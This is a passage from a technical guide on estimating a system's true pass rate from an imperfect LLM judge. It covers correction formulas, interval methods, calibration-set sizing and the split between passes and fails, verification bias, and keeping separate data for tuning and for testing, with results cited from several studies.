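4. Repeat thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

For the example judge, this gives a range of about 0.73 to 0.95. Keeping the raw pass rate p fixed is harmless with 10,000 outputs labeled only by the judge. With 200, the sampling error in p would by itself give the corrected estimate a standard error of four percentage points, and the procedure would omit it. Fiedler, as well as Edwards and colleagues, describe versions that account for this error by resampling both datasets.

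### Where the methods differ with few labels

In the running example, the methods agree to within about five points at each end of the interval. They can disagree much more when the judge makes no errors on a small class. Suppose the judge had rejected all 10 fails instead of 8, and the team then used it on 10,000 outputs from a weaker system, where it accepted 40%. If the judge's rates are the same for both systems, the corrected estimate is 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44.

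| Method | 8 of 10 fails rejected, p = 0.80 | 10 of 10 fails rejected, p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Bayesian integral | 0.70 to 0.96 | 0.17 to 0.47 |
| Random draws | 0.73 to 0.97 | 0.19 to 0.47 |
| Adjusted interval | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.24 to 0.49 |
| Resampling | 0.73 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.48 |

A judge with a long-run TNR of 0.80 could plausibly reject all ten failing outputs in the calibration set. At that TNR, many of the outputs it accepted would be fails, and the corrected estimate would be 0.29. The first three methods account for this possibility, but resampling cannot. If the judge accepted no fails in the calibration set, no resample can contain an accepted fail, so the TNR is 1 every time. If the judge had made no errors in either class, the resampling interval would have zero width, as the Wald interval does.

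Resampling can also produce a sample with no fails, which leaves the TNR undefined. With 3 fails in a calibration set of 30, this happens in about 4% of resamples. Random draws or the adjusted interval are therefore better choices when the judge made only a few errors in either class, and both are quick to compute.

### How well the adjusted interval performs

Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted interval in a simulation. Their judge had a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, and they tried true pass rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. For each rate, they generated 1,000 outputs scored only by the judge and 100 calibration labels per class, and repeated this 10,000 times. They calculated one interval from the raw score alone and another with the correction.

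The raw score's interval almost never contained the true pass rate, except at a few pass rates. For instance, when the true pass rate was 0.50, the raw score averaged 0.60 and its interval extended only three points either way, so it almost always missed. The corrected interval contained the true pass rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 values. The results were similar with 500 calibration labels, and for judges with other combinations of 0.7 and 0.9 accuracy on the two classes.

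The simulation confirms that the interval works when its assumptions hold. The simulated judge had the same TPR and TNR on both datasets, and each class had 100 labels. The simulation did not cover cases with ten labeled fails, or a judge whose rates change from one dataset to the other.

Lee and colleagues' second test used real human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They estimated each model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which people preferred its answer to that of a randomly chosen opponent. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs. For each of six models, they randomly split the pairs 100 times, with 10% going to the calibration set and 90% to the test set.

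| Model | Coverage of 95% interval | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B | 96% | 0.193 |
| Claude-v1 | 95% | 0.262 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 97% | 0.256 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 0.210 |
| LLaMA-13B | 99% | 0.267 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 0.178 |

The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and coverage was at least 95%. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. A model with a corrected win rate of 50% and an interval of average width could have a true win rate from about 39% to 61%, which often isn't precise enough to tell whether it beats its opponents. The test conditions were also favourable, because random splitting makes the calibration pairs resemble the test pairs.

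### Win rates

The same correction applies to win rates because a comparison also has two possible outcomes. If "pass" means that people prefer system A's output to system B's, then θ is A's true win rate and p is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks A. The TPR is how often the judge picks A when people prefer A, and the TNR is how often it picks B when they prefer B.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) derive the correction in this form in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*. They estimate θ with random draws, a method they call Bayesian win rate sampling. They draw the judge's two rates and its raw win rate from beta posteriors 10,000 times, as in the procedure above. With several judges, they pool all the draws. They then smooth the draws into a curve and report its mean or mode.

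The results were mixed. One experiment compared GPT-2 with other text generators on three datasets, using judge error rates calculated from human labels on a different pair of systems. The table shows the average absolute error in the estimated win rate.

| Dataset | Raw win rate | Sampling, mean | Sampling, mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA (stories) | 0.079 | 0.129 | 0.095 |
| OpenMEVA-MANS (stories) | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.102 |
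| SummEval (summaries) | 0.167 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The correction clearly helped on the summaries, where the raw win rate was furthest from the truth. It made the estimate worse on HANNA, and on OpenMEVA-MANS it either had no effect or made the estimate worse. Gao and colleagues warn that error rates borrowed from another pair of systems can produce a large bias when the judge's accuracy differs between the two pairs.

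The judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also weak by current standards. Their average rates across the three datasets imply a J between 0.23 and 0.35, depending on the model and prompt, so the correction multiplies errors roughly three to four times.

When the labels came from the same pair of systems, the estimates improved as the labelled share grew. Labelling about 30% of the comparisons was generally enough to do better than the raw win rate, except with sampling on OpenMEVA-MANS. The mode was consistently more accurate than the mean in these tests. A draw with J close to zero can give a corrected win rate far outside 0 to 1, and a few such draws can shift the mean substantially while barely affecting the mode or median.

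## How the numbers of passes and fails set the width of the estimate

The corrected estimate for the example system is 0.857, with a 95% interval that extends roughly ten points either way. An approximate formula for its variance shows how much of that width comes from the 90 passes, the 10 fails and the 10,000 verdicts:

Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/N + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n1 + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/n0] / J²

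The square root of this variance is the standard error used in the adjusted interval, before the adjustments are applied. Lee and colleagues derive the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and Choi and colleagues give the same formula with the false-positive rate (1 − TNR) in place of the TNR.

### Reading the formula

The correction combines three measured rates: p, the TPR and the TNR. Each has binomial variance r(1 − r)/n, where r is the rate and n is the number of observations. A small error in one rate changes the corrected estimate by that error times a slope, which is 1/J for p, −θ/J for the TPR and (1 − θ)/J for the TNR. The formula comes from the delta method, which multiplies each variance by the square of its slope and adds the results. Adding them this way requires the errors to be independent, so the human-labelled outputs must be separate from the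 judged-only ones.

The slopes for the TPR and TNR differ because each rate applies to only one class. If the team overestimates the example judge's TPR by one point, the corrected estimate drops by 1.2 points, because 86% of the outputs are passes. The same error in the TNR raises the estimate by only 0.2 points, because 14% are fails.

| Rate | Standard error of the rate | Size of the slope | Contribution to the error in θ |
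|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate, p | 0.004 | 1.43 | 0.006 |
| TPR | 0.032 | 1.22 | 0.039 |
| TNR | 0.126 | 0.20 | 0.026 |

The three terms inside the brackets are 0.000016, 0.00073 and 0.00033. They add up to 0.00108, and dividing by J² = 0.49 gives 0.0022. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.047. For comparison, the share of passes among the 100 human labels has a standard error of 0.03.

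The ten fails account for about 30% of the variance in the estimate of θ, the 90 passes for 68% and the 10,000 verdicts for under 2%. The ten fails accounted for 93% of the variance in J, where errors in the TPR and TNR count equally. Their share is lower for θ because fails are a small share of the system's outputs, which greatly reduces the effect of uncertainty in the TNR.

An eleventh fail would still help about four times as much as a ninety-first pass. It would reduce the sum in the brackets by 0.000030, whereas the pass would reduce it by 0.000008.

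A weak judge increases the standard error in two ways. As its rates fall towards 0.5, the terms TPR(1 − TPR) and TNR(1 − TNR) grow, and J² shrinks. On the same calibration set and the same system, a judge with a TPR and a TNR of 0.60 would have a sum in the brackets 2.3 times the example judge's and a J² 12 times smaller. The standard error would be 0.25, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

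The formula assumes that the errors are small enough for a linear approximation, which is doubtful with only ten fails. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from 0.77 to 0.95, whereas the full Bayesian calculation gave 0.70 to 0.96. The formula misses part of the lower tail because it ignores that a low TNR also lowers J. It is better for planning a calibration set than for reporting a final interval.

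### The precision floor

Only the first term contains N, the number of outputs with a judge verdict but no human label. More verdicts make the estimate of p more precise, but they don't show how often the judge is wrong, so the other two terms stay the same. With 90 passes and 10 fails, the example's standard error changes with N as follows.

| Judged-only outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.074 |
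| 1,000 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 0.047 |
| Unlimited | 0.047 |

The human labels become the larger source of uncertainty once there are about 150 verdicts. After that, the main way to narrow the interval is to have people label more outputs or to find a better judge. Four times as many human labels in each class would halve the uncertainty that remains however many verdicts are added, to 0.023.

Verdicts also cost money, and Choi and colleagues work out the cheapest mix of human labels and verdicts for a given precision. The best number of verdicts per human label grows with the square root of the ratio of a label's cost to a verdict's cost. If a label costs 1,000 times as much as a verdict, the example judge should mark about 40 outputs per label, or 4,000 for 100 labels. If a label costs 100 times as much, the judge should mark about 13 per label.

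The floor also limits comparisons between systems. Von Däniken and colleagues calculate the measurable difference, the smallest gap between two systems' pass rates that would be statistically significant at the 5% level. It is about 2.8 times the standard error of each estimate when both are equally precise. If two systems were evaluated like the example, each with its own calibration set, their pass rates would need to differ by about 13 percentage points.

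The calculation uses the human labels twice, once to estimate the metric's TPR and TNR and once as direct evidence about the pass rate. The figures below are for systems with a true pass rate of 0.60.

| Metric's TPR and TNR | Human labels | 1,000 automated ratings | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 0.124 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.059 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
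| 0.70 | 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

With a metric accuracy of 0.70 and 100 human labels, collecting a hundred times as many automated ratings lowers the smallest measurable difference by a tenth of a point. With an accuracy of 0.99 and 1,000 labels, the same increase cuts it by two thirds. Large sets of automated ratings are worth collecting only when the judge is accurate and the calibration set is already large.

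These figures come from simulated experiments in which every count equals its expected value. Von Däniken and colleagues say it is unclear how exact the figures are. They then tried the method on two real evaluations.

### Translation and chatbot evaluations

WMT21 was a 2021 evaluation of machine translation. Experts annotated 527 English-to-German translations from each system, and von Däniken and colleagues counted a translation as a pass only if it had no mistakes. About 65% of the translations passed. Several automated metrics also each provided 1,000 ratings per system. SacreBLEU, the most popular metric, had a TPR and a TNR of about 0.52, and BleuRT, the best, had about 0.60 for both.

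They considered a cheaper evaluation that used only 100 human labels to measure each system's pass rate directly, but still used all 527 to estimate the metric's error rates. Without a metric, the smallest difference they could measure was 13.1 points. They calculated that 10,000 SacreBLEU ratings would reduce this only to 12.0, and that even a billion ratings would not reduce it further.

SacreBLEU's J is about 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.05 from 527 calibration labels, so we can't tell whether the metric does better than chance. More ratings would make the estimate of p almost exact, but p gives almost no information about θ when J is this close to 0. Even the drop to 12.0 looks too large for such a weak metric, judging by the variance formula.

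The results with real ratings were much the same. With all 527 human labels, the probability that Facebook AI's system was better than Huawei's was 0.998, based on pass rates of 0.67 and 0.58. With 100 labels it was 0.904, short of the 0.975 needed for significance. Adding 1,000 SacreBLEU ratings raised it to 0.918, and adding 1,000 BleuRT ratings instead raised it to 0.933.

In the second evaluation, Spot the Bot, annotators read conversations between chatbots and decided whether each speaker was a human or a bot. A chatbot passed if every annotator took it for a human. Each chatbot had about 600 human labels and 10,000 automated ratings from the USR metric.

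Von Däniken and colleagues varied the number of calibration labels while keeping the number of automated ratings at 10,000. For a metric with both rates at 0.60, going from 600 to 5,000 labels reduced the smallest measurable difference from 0.11 to 0.08. For a metric with both rates at 0.52, extra labels made almost no difference, because they make the estimate of a metric's accuracy more precise but don't improve the metric itself.

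The USR ratings added little to the human labels. With 100 human labels, the probability that Blenderbot was a better chatbot than Lost in Conversation was 0.882, and adding the 10,000 USR ratings raised it to 0.889. With all 600 human labels and no metric, it was 0.999.

Both evaluations used metrics from 2021 or earlier, and their J was 0.2 or less in the cases above. A current LLM judge may do much better on the same tasks. That would lower the floor but not remove it.

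### The best split between passes and fails

Suppose the team can collect m human labels and choose how many are passes (n1) and how many are fails (n0). Let A = θ√(TPR(1 − TPR)) and B = (1 − θ)√(TNR(1 − TNR)). The part of the variance that depends on the split is (A²/n1 + B²/n0)/J².

One more pass reduces this sum by about A²/n1², and one more fail reduces it by about B²/n0². If the two reductions differ, the team can do better by swapping a label of one class for a label of the other. At the best split they are equal, which means that A/n1 = B/n0, or:

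n1 : n0 = θ√(TPR(1 − TPR)) : (1 − θ)√(TNR(1 − TNR))

For the example judge, the best split is 0.857 × 0.3 to 0.143 × 0.4, or about 82 passes to 18 fails, which lowers the standard error from 0.047 to 0.045. If the system's true pass rate were 0.50, the best split would be about 43 passes to 57 fails, with more fails because the judge is less reliable on them.

A random sample is often close to the best split already. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for a calibration set drawn at random from the system's outputs. About θm of the labels are then passes and (1 − θ)m are fails, so the last two terms simplify to:

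[θ × TPR(1 − TPR) + (1 − θ) × TNR(1 − TNR)] / m

Each class now counts in proportion to its share of the outputs. If the TPR and TNR are equal, the best split of labels between passes and fails is θ to 1 − θ, which random sampling gives on average. The further apart the two rates are, the more choosing the split deliberately can help. The table compares the example judge with a more lenient one, for 100 human labels, 10,000 verdicts and a true pass rate of 0.857.

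| Calibration set | TPR 0.90, TNR 0.80 | TPR 0.99, TNR 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample (86 passes, 14 fails) | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| Equal split (50 and 50) | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| Best split | 0.045 (82 and 18) | 0.027 (55 and 45) |

For the example judge, an equal split is worse than random sampling because it takes labels away from the passes, which contribute most of the uncertainty in θ. An equal split is nearly ideal for the lenient judge, which almost never rejects a pass. A few dozen labeled passes are therefore enough to estimate its TPR precisely, and the remaining labels reduce the uncertainty more if they go to fails.

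Small departures from the best split increase the variance only slightly. If a share f of the labels are passes and the best share is f*, the calibration part of the variance exceeds its minimum by a fraction (f − f*)²/[f(1 − f)]. The example's actual split, 90 to 10, puts it 7% above the minimum, which about seven more labels would offset. An equal split would put it 40% above.

Choi and colleagues call the best split an "oracle allocation" because it depends on θ, TPR and TNR, none of which the team knows in advance. Using this split would also require the team to select outputs by class, but nobody knows an output's class until a person labels it.

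### Measuring the TNR or measuring the pass rate

One reason to label many fails is to measure the TNR itself. Only fails count toward that estimate. For a TNR of about 0.80, an interval ten points wide needs roughly 250 fails, however rare they are among the system's outputs. A team needs this precision if the judge will block bad outputs before they reach users, because the TNR is then the share of bad outputs that the judge catches.

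If the aim is to know θ for the system at hand, the TNR matters only in proportion to the share of fails. Suppose the team behind the running example can add 240 labels to its 90 passes and 10 fails:

| 240 extra labels | Passes and fails | Width of 95% interval for TNR | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fails | 90 and 250 | 0.10 | 0.039 |
| Random sample | 296 and 44 | 0.24 | 0.025 |

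If all the added labels are fails, the estimate of the TNR is good, but the TPR, and therefore θ, stays almost as uncertain as before. The random sample gives a much better estimate of θ but a mediocre one of the TNR.

Von Däniken and colleagues expect small classes to be a problem mainly for systems with pass rates above 0.9 or below 0.1. Even for these systems, the small class can add little to the variance in θ. At a 95% pass rate, a random sample of 100 labels has about five fails, and with the example judge's rates, those five would contribute less than a tenth of the variance.

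The balance changes if the team applies the same calibration set to a weaker system. With 90 passes and 10 fails, the standard error for a system with a 50% pass rate would be 0.093, assuming the judge's rates stay the same. The ten fails would account for 94% of the variance. A team that expects to reuse its labels this way has good reason to collect more fails than it needs for its current system.

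### Choosing the split from a pilot

Lee and colleagues propose an algorithm for teams that don't know the judge's rates in advance. It takes a total budget of m labels and the raw pass rate p from the judged-only set:

1. Label a small pilot set with equal numbers of passes and fails, such as ten of each.
2. Estimate the TPR and TNR from the pilot, adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class.
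3. Calculate the ratio of the judge's error rates, κ = (1 − TNR)/(1 − TPR).
4. Set the number of passes to m / [1 + (1/p − 1)√κ], rounded to a whole number, and make the rest fails.
5. If this gives either class fewer labels than the pilot already has, keep the pilot's number for that class.

Step 4 approximates the best split. It uses p in place of θ and treats TNR/TPR as 1, which is reasonable only if both rates are close to 1. With the example judge's exact rates, it would give 74 passes and 26 fails instead of 82 and 18, with a standard error of 0.046, about the same as for a random sample.

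Using p without correcting it first makes the rule more stable. Suppose the judge gets 9 of 10 pilot passes and 8 of 10 pilot fails right. The algorithm then chooses 77 passes and 23 fails. If the team first used the pilot to correct p and put the result into the exact formula, θ would be 0.94 and the split would be 93 to 7, which is worse.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm in the same simulation as the adjusted interval (TPR 0.9, TNR 0.7), again with 200 calibration labels in total. The algorithm gave shorter intervals than an equal split, both in this case and for other combinations of rates. Lee and colleagues did not compare it with a random sample. Assuming that the pilot estimates the rates perfectly, the variance formula gives the following interval lengths.

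| True pass rate | Equal split | Pilot algorithm | Random sample | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.242 | 0.228 | 0.227 |
| 0.50 | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.206 | 0.202 |
| 0.90 | 0.194 | 0.168 | 0.166 | 0.164 |

When the pass rate is far from one half, the algorithm shortens the interval by 13% to 16%, but a random sample shortens it slightly more and doesn't require a pilot. So most of the gain comes from not splitting the labels equally between passes and fails.

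Choosing the split between passes and fails can help more when the judge is lenient, but a pilot of ten per class is too small to get the full benefit. If the judge with a TPR of 0.99 and a TNR of 0.60 gets all ten pilot passes and six of the ten pilot fails right, the TPR estimate in step 2 is only 0.92. The algorithm then selects 81 passes and 19 fails, while the best split is 55 passes and 45 fails. The resulting standard error is 0.032, compared with 0.035 for a random sample and 0.027 for the best split. Including more passes in the pilot would help, and they are easy to find when most outputs are good.

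### How many labels a given width requires

Because verdicts are cheap, a team can treat N as very large and calculate how many human labels it needs for the width it wants. Lee and colleagues plot interval length against calibration set size for this purpose. For a judge with a TPR of 0.9, a TNR of 0.7 and a raw pass rate of 0.3, they say that an interval shorter than 0.1 requires about 200 calibration labels.

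The paper's own interval formula instead gives a length of about 0.13 for 200 labels split equally, and shortening it to 0.1 takes about 360 labels. The example is also unusually favourable. This judge would give a raw pass rate of 0.3 to a system with no passes, so the corrected estimate is 0 and the formula cuts off the lower half of the interval. At a raw pass rate of 0.5, where the corrected estimate is 0.33, an interval of length 0.1 takes about 880 labels.

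For the example judge and system, a random calibration sample would need to be about this large:

| Margin either side of θ | Human labels, with 10,000 verdicts | Fails among them | Human labels, with unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 11 | 80 |
| 5 points | 330 | 47 | 310 |
| 3 points | 1,010 | 145 | 870 |
| 2 points | 2,860 | 408 | 1,960 |

The figure in the first row is optimistic because the normal approximation is poor with only 11 fails. In the last row, the number of verdicts matters again, because with thousands of human labels the sampling error in p is no longer negligible. A larger judged-only set would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 900.

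## Collecting enough human labels of both classes

A team learns an output's class only by labelling it, so collecting enough examples of the rarer class takes many labels. If 5% of a system's outputs are fails, finding 50 of them takes about 1,000 random labels. Choi and colleagues leave this screening effort out of their comparisons, so the label savings they report are a best case. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a study of false statements in scientific peer reviews, the errors were even rarer. Two experts checked 1,161 real reviews against the submitted papers and found 20 hallucinations, or one for every 58 reviews.

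### Turning a margin of error into a labelling budget

To estimate one of the judge's rates to within a margin of d on either side, a team needs about this many labels in the relevant class:

n = z² × r(1 − r) / d²

Here r is the rate the team expects and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an expected TNR of 0.80 and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or 62 fails. Dividing n by the class's share of all outputs gives the total number of randomly chosen outputs to label. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, credit this version to a 1996 paper by Buderer. They advise calculating a total for each rate and using the larger.

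| Share of outputs that are fails | TNR of 0.80, within 10 points | TNR of 0.80, within 5 points | TPR of 0.90, within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 490 | 280 |
| 20% | 310 | 1,230 | 170 |
| 10% | 610 | 2,460 | 150 |
| 5% | 1,230 | 4,920 | 150 |
| 2% | 3,070 | 12,290 | 140 |

Annotators in Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback needed about six and a half minutes per output. At that pace, 1,230 labels would take about 135 hours.

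The formula slightly underestimates the number of labels needed because it relies on the same normal approximation as the Wald interval. For a rate of 0.90 and an interval ten points wide, it gives 139 labels in the class, while the exact-interval tables in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) imply 158. If the team expects the judge to be perfect, the formula gives zero labels because r(1 − r) is zero, so the lower bounds for judges with no observed errors are a better guide.

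The totals are also averages, so a random sample of 1,000 outputs with a 5% fail rate has only about an even chance of containing at least 50 fails. For a 95% chance, the team should plan to label about 1,240 outputs.

Bujang questions whether the largest studies are worth running. Measuring a sensitivity of 70% to within 2.5 points takes 26,580 people if 5% of them have the disease, which is hard to justify for such a mediocre test. Similarly, if a pilot suggests that a judge's TNR is 0.50, improving the prompt is a better use of the next month than measuring the TNR precisely.

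### Random samples and stopping rules

A simple random sample is the safest design because it represents both classes in their natural proportions and lets you estimate the pass rate directly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, calls random selection "not optional" and recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition. That minimum is meant for correcting an average score and is far too low for measuring a judge's TNR on a good system. At a 5% fail rate, 30 random outputs contain one or two fails on average, and about one such sample in five contains none.

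A team can instead keep labelling random outputs until it has found a set number of fails. This guarantees the precision of the TNR but makes the total number of labels unpredictable. If 5% of outputs fail, finding 50 fails takes 1,000 labels on average, and usually between 750 and 1,300.

The beta posteriors for the TPR and TNR remain valid under this rule as long as the decision to stop depends only on the human labels. A team that also watches the judge's verdicts and stops when the TNR looks good will overestimate the TNR. The rule also makes the share of fails in the sample slightly too high as an estimate of the fail rate, because the last label is always a fail. With 10 fails, it is too high by about a tenth of the fail rate, and with 50, by about a fiftieth. Leaving the last output out of the calculation removes this bias.

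### Adding fails from other sources

Many teams can get fails more easily from old bug reports, customer complaints or deliberately damaged outputs. If the calibration set's fails come from these sources, the measured TNR may differ from the judge's TNR on the fails the system really produces.

Known fails are often the obvious ones. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course text from the University of California, San Francisco, notes that when studies recruit sick people separately, they tend to include clearer cases than doctors see in practice. But known fails can also be unusually hard for the judge. If a product already blocks every output the judge rejects, customers can complain only about fails the judge accepted, and the judge's TNR on those complaints will be close to zero.

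Synthetic fails are often too easy to detect. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests whether models can locate errors in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an F1 score of 0.64 on errors that the researchers inserted and 0.10 on errors that captioning models had made. GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) found a similar gap for detectors that compare the meanings of texts numerically. These detectors had no false alarms when the wrong answers came from other questions, but a 100% false-alarm rate on ChatGPT's own hallucinations, most of which were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences.

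Some kinds of error are harder for a judge to detect than others. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into radiology reports. The judges found most of the invented findings, but they undercounted deleted findings whenever a report was missing more than one. A calibration set made up mostly of invented findings would therefore overestimate the judge's TNR for a system that tends to omit findings.

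An error in the TNR distorts the corrected pass rate most for weak systems. Suppose the example judge rejects 95% of synthetic fails but only 80% of real ones. For the system with a raw pass rate of 0.80, using 0.95 in the correction formula gives an estimate of 0.88 instead of 0.86. For a system with a raw pass rate of 0.40, the same error gives 0.41 instead of 0.29.

*Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (Yan, 2025) recommends at least 50 to 100 fails in a set of 200 or more outputs, and suggests running a smaller, less capable model on the same task to get them. Such a model fails without being told to, so its mistakes should be more realistic than planted ones. They may still be easier to spot than those of the stronger model under test, so the team should also label some of the stronger model's fails and compare the share the judge catches in each group.

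Someone should also read the synthetic fails. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports that an output limit silently cut off the hallucinated text in every Turkish item from one of two generators. Four robustness checks missed the fault because they measured only the judges' aggregate behaviour, but reading the raw text revealed it.

### Sampling by the judge's verdict

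A useful judge rejects fails more often than passes, so real fails are more common among its rejections than among outputs overall. Yan suggests running the judge on unlabelled outputs and giving human annotators the likely failures first. This finds fails quickly, but the TPR and TNR calculated from the resulting counts are badly wrong.

Suppose the example judge marks 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are actually passes and 100 are actually fails. It accepts 830 and rejects 170. The team then labels 100 randomly chosen outputs from each of the judge's two groups.

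| | Among all 1,000 outputs | Expected among the 200 labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted passes | 810 | 97.6 |
| Rejected passes | 90 | 52.9 |
| Accepted fails | 20 | 2.4 |
| Rejected fails | 80 | 47.1 |

The team gets about 50 fails, compared with 20 in a random sample of the same size. But the raw counts give a TPR of 97.6 / 150.5 = 0.65 and a TNR of 47.1 / 49.5 = 0.95, when the true rates are 0.90 and 0.80. The team labelled 59% of the rejected outputs and only 12% of the accepted ones, so rejections are over-represented in both classes, which makes the estimated TPR too low and the estimated TNR too high.

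Epidemiologists call this verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It arises in medicine because doctors rarely order a biopsy after a normal scan. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 had a biopsy and 50 of those had cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 had a biopsy and 5 of those had cancer. Using only the patients who had biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 91% and its specificity is 58%. The correction lowers sensitivity to 57% and raises specificity to 91%.

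### Weighting the labels

The correction weights each label by the number of outputs it represents, so each labelled acceptance counts as 8.3 outputs (830/100) and each labelled rejection as 1.7 (170/100). Multiplying the expected counts by these weights restores the original counts of 810, 90, 20 and 80, which give the correct TPR and TNR.

A beta posterior on the raw counts doesn't help because it is centred on the wrong values. Suppose the labelled sample has 98 passes and 2 fails among the outputs the judge accepted, and 53 passes and 47 fails among those it rejected. The raw counts give a 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.72 for the TPR and 0.86 to 0.99 for the TNR. Neither interval contains the true rate, and labelling more outputs the same way would only narrow them.

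Multiplying the counts by their weights before calculating the posterior would also be wrong, since 200 labels would then count as 1,000. The posteriors should instead describe the share of passes within each verdict. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that these shares stay unbiased when the test result alone determines who is checked. The TPR and TNR then follow from them:

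1. Draw the share of passes among accepted outputs from Beta(99, 3), the share among rejected outputs from Beta(54, 48), and the judge's acceptance rate from Beta(831, 171).
2. Multiply these to get the shares of all outputs that are accepted passes, rejected passes, accepted fails and rejected fails.
3. Divide accepted passes by all passes for the TPR, and rejected fails by all fails for the TNR.
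4. Repeat at least 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

This gives about 0.87 to 0.92 for the TPR and 0.57 to 0.94 for the TNR. The two rates in each draw depend on the same three values, so they are no longer independent. The team should keep each draw's TPR and TNR together when it puts them into the correction formula.

The interval for the TNR is wide for a sample with 49 fails. A random sample of 200 outputs in which the judge rejected 16 of 20 fails would give about 0.58 to 0.92. The weighted TNR depends mainly on how many fails the judge accepted, and the team found only two. The estimate was 0.83, but it would have been 0.91 with one accepted fail and 1 with none. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example, where having one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They conclude that the standard corrections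 are inadequate when there are so few missed cases.

Labelling equal numbers of acceptances and rejections is therefore a poor way to measure the TNR. The best split of the 200 labels for that purpose would be about 170 acceptances and 30 rejections, close to what a random sample contains. But compared with a random sample, an equal split roughly halves the standard error of the TPR and lowers that of the pass rate from 2.1 points to about 1.6. You can calculate the pass rate here without the TPR or TNR, by adding up the share of passes in each group, weighted by the group's size: 0.83 × 0.98 + 0.17 × 0.53 = 0.90.

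Dividing the labels equally does not always improve the estimate of the pass rate. Choi and colleagues used 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy after grouping its answers by the model's stated confidence. Because some groups were very small, taking the same number of labels from every group gave a typical error of 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 points when the number of labels was proportional to group size.

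The weights work only if the team picks outputs at random within each verdict. If annotators also pick acceptances that look suspicious, the share of passes among the labeled acceptances will be too low. If the team labels only rejections, no weighting can correct the TNR estimate, because the sample cannot include any fails that the judge accepted.

### Separate outputs for tuning and measuring

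Teams usually improve a judge by reading its mistakes and changing its prompt. The outputs they use for this can no longer show how accurate the judge is. Suppose ten prompts all have a true TNR of 0.80 and make their errors independently. If a team tries them on the same 30 fails and keeps the one with the highest score, the winner's observed TNR will average about 0.90. On new fails, it will average 0.80. A beta posterior calculated from the winning score does not correct for this selection.

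Arawjo compares the practice to p-hacking, the search for an analysis that gives a significant result, and counts even informal prompt changes made after looking at disagreements as instances of the practice. Outputs quoted in the prompt as examples are even worse test items, because the prompt already contains their labels.

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend 100 to 200 labelled outputs for each type of failure. The team uses 10% to 20% of them as examples in the judge's prompt, 40% to 45% to revise the prompt, and the rest as a test set, which it uses only once. They also recommend that the test set have 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails, or at least 60 outputs. With 100 labels, the test set would have at most 45. Getting 30 of each takes about 135 labels in total, assuming that half of them are fails.

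The margins of error are wide at these sizes. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator* (2026), a checklist for coding agents, suggests about 50 passes and 50 fails before a similar split, and has developers revise the judge until both rates exceed 90% on the revision set. The split leaves roughly 22 fails for the final test. If the judge rejects 20 of them, its observed TNR is 0.91, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.97.

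Real fails from a random sample are scarce, so it makes sense to save most of them for the test set and use synthetic ones for revising the prompt. *DetailVerifyBench* offers some support for this, since it suggests that scores on its synthetic errors can still reflect how models compare on real errors, even though the synthetic ones were much too easy. That comparison is enough for choosing between two prompts, but the correction formula needs the actual TNR.

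### Several outputs from one conversation

A judge that misinterprets what a customer wants may misjudge every reply in that conversation, so several labels from one conversation give less information about the judge's accuracy than the same number from separate conversations. Survey statisticians measure this reduction with the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of labelled outputs per group (here, a conversation) and ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors within a group. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective number of independent labels.

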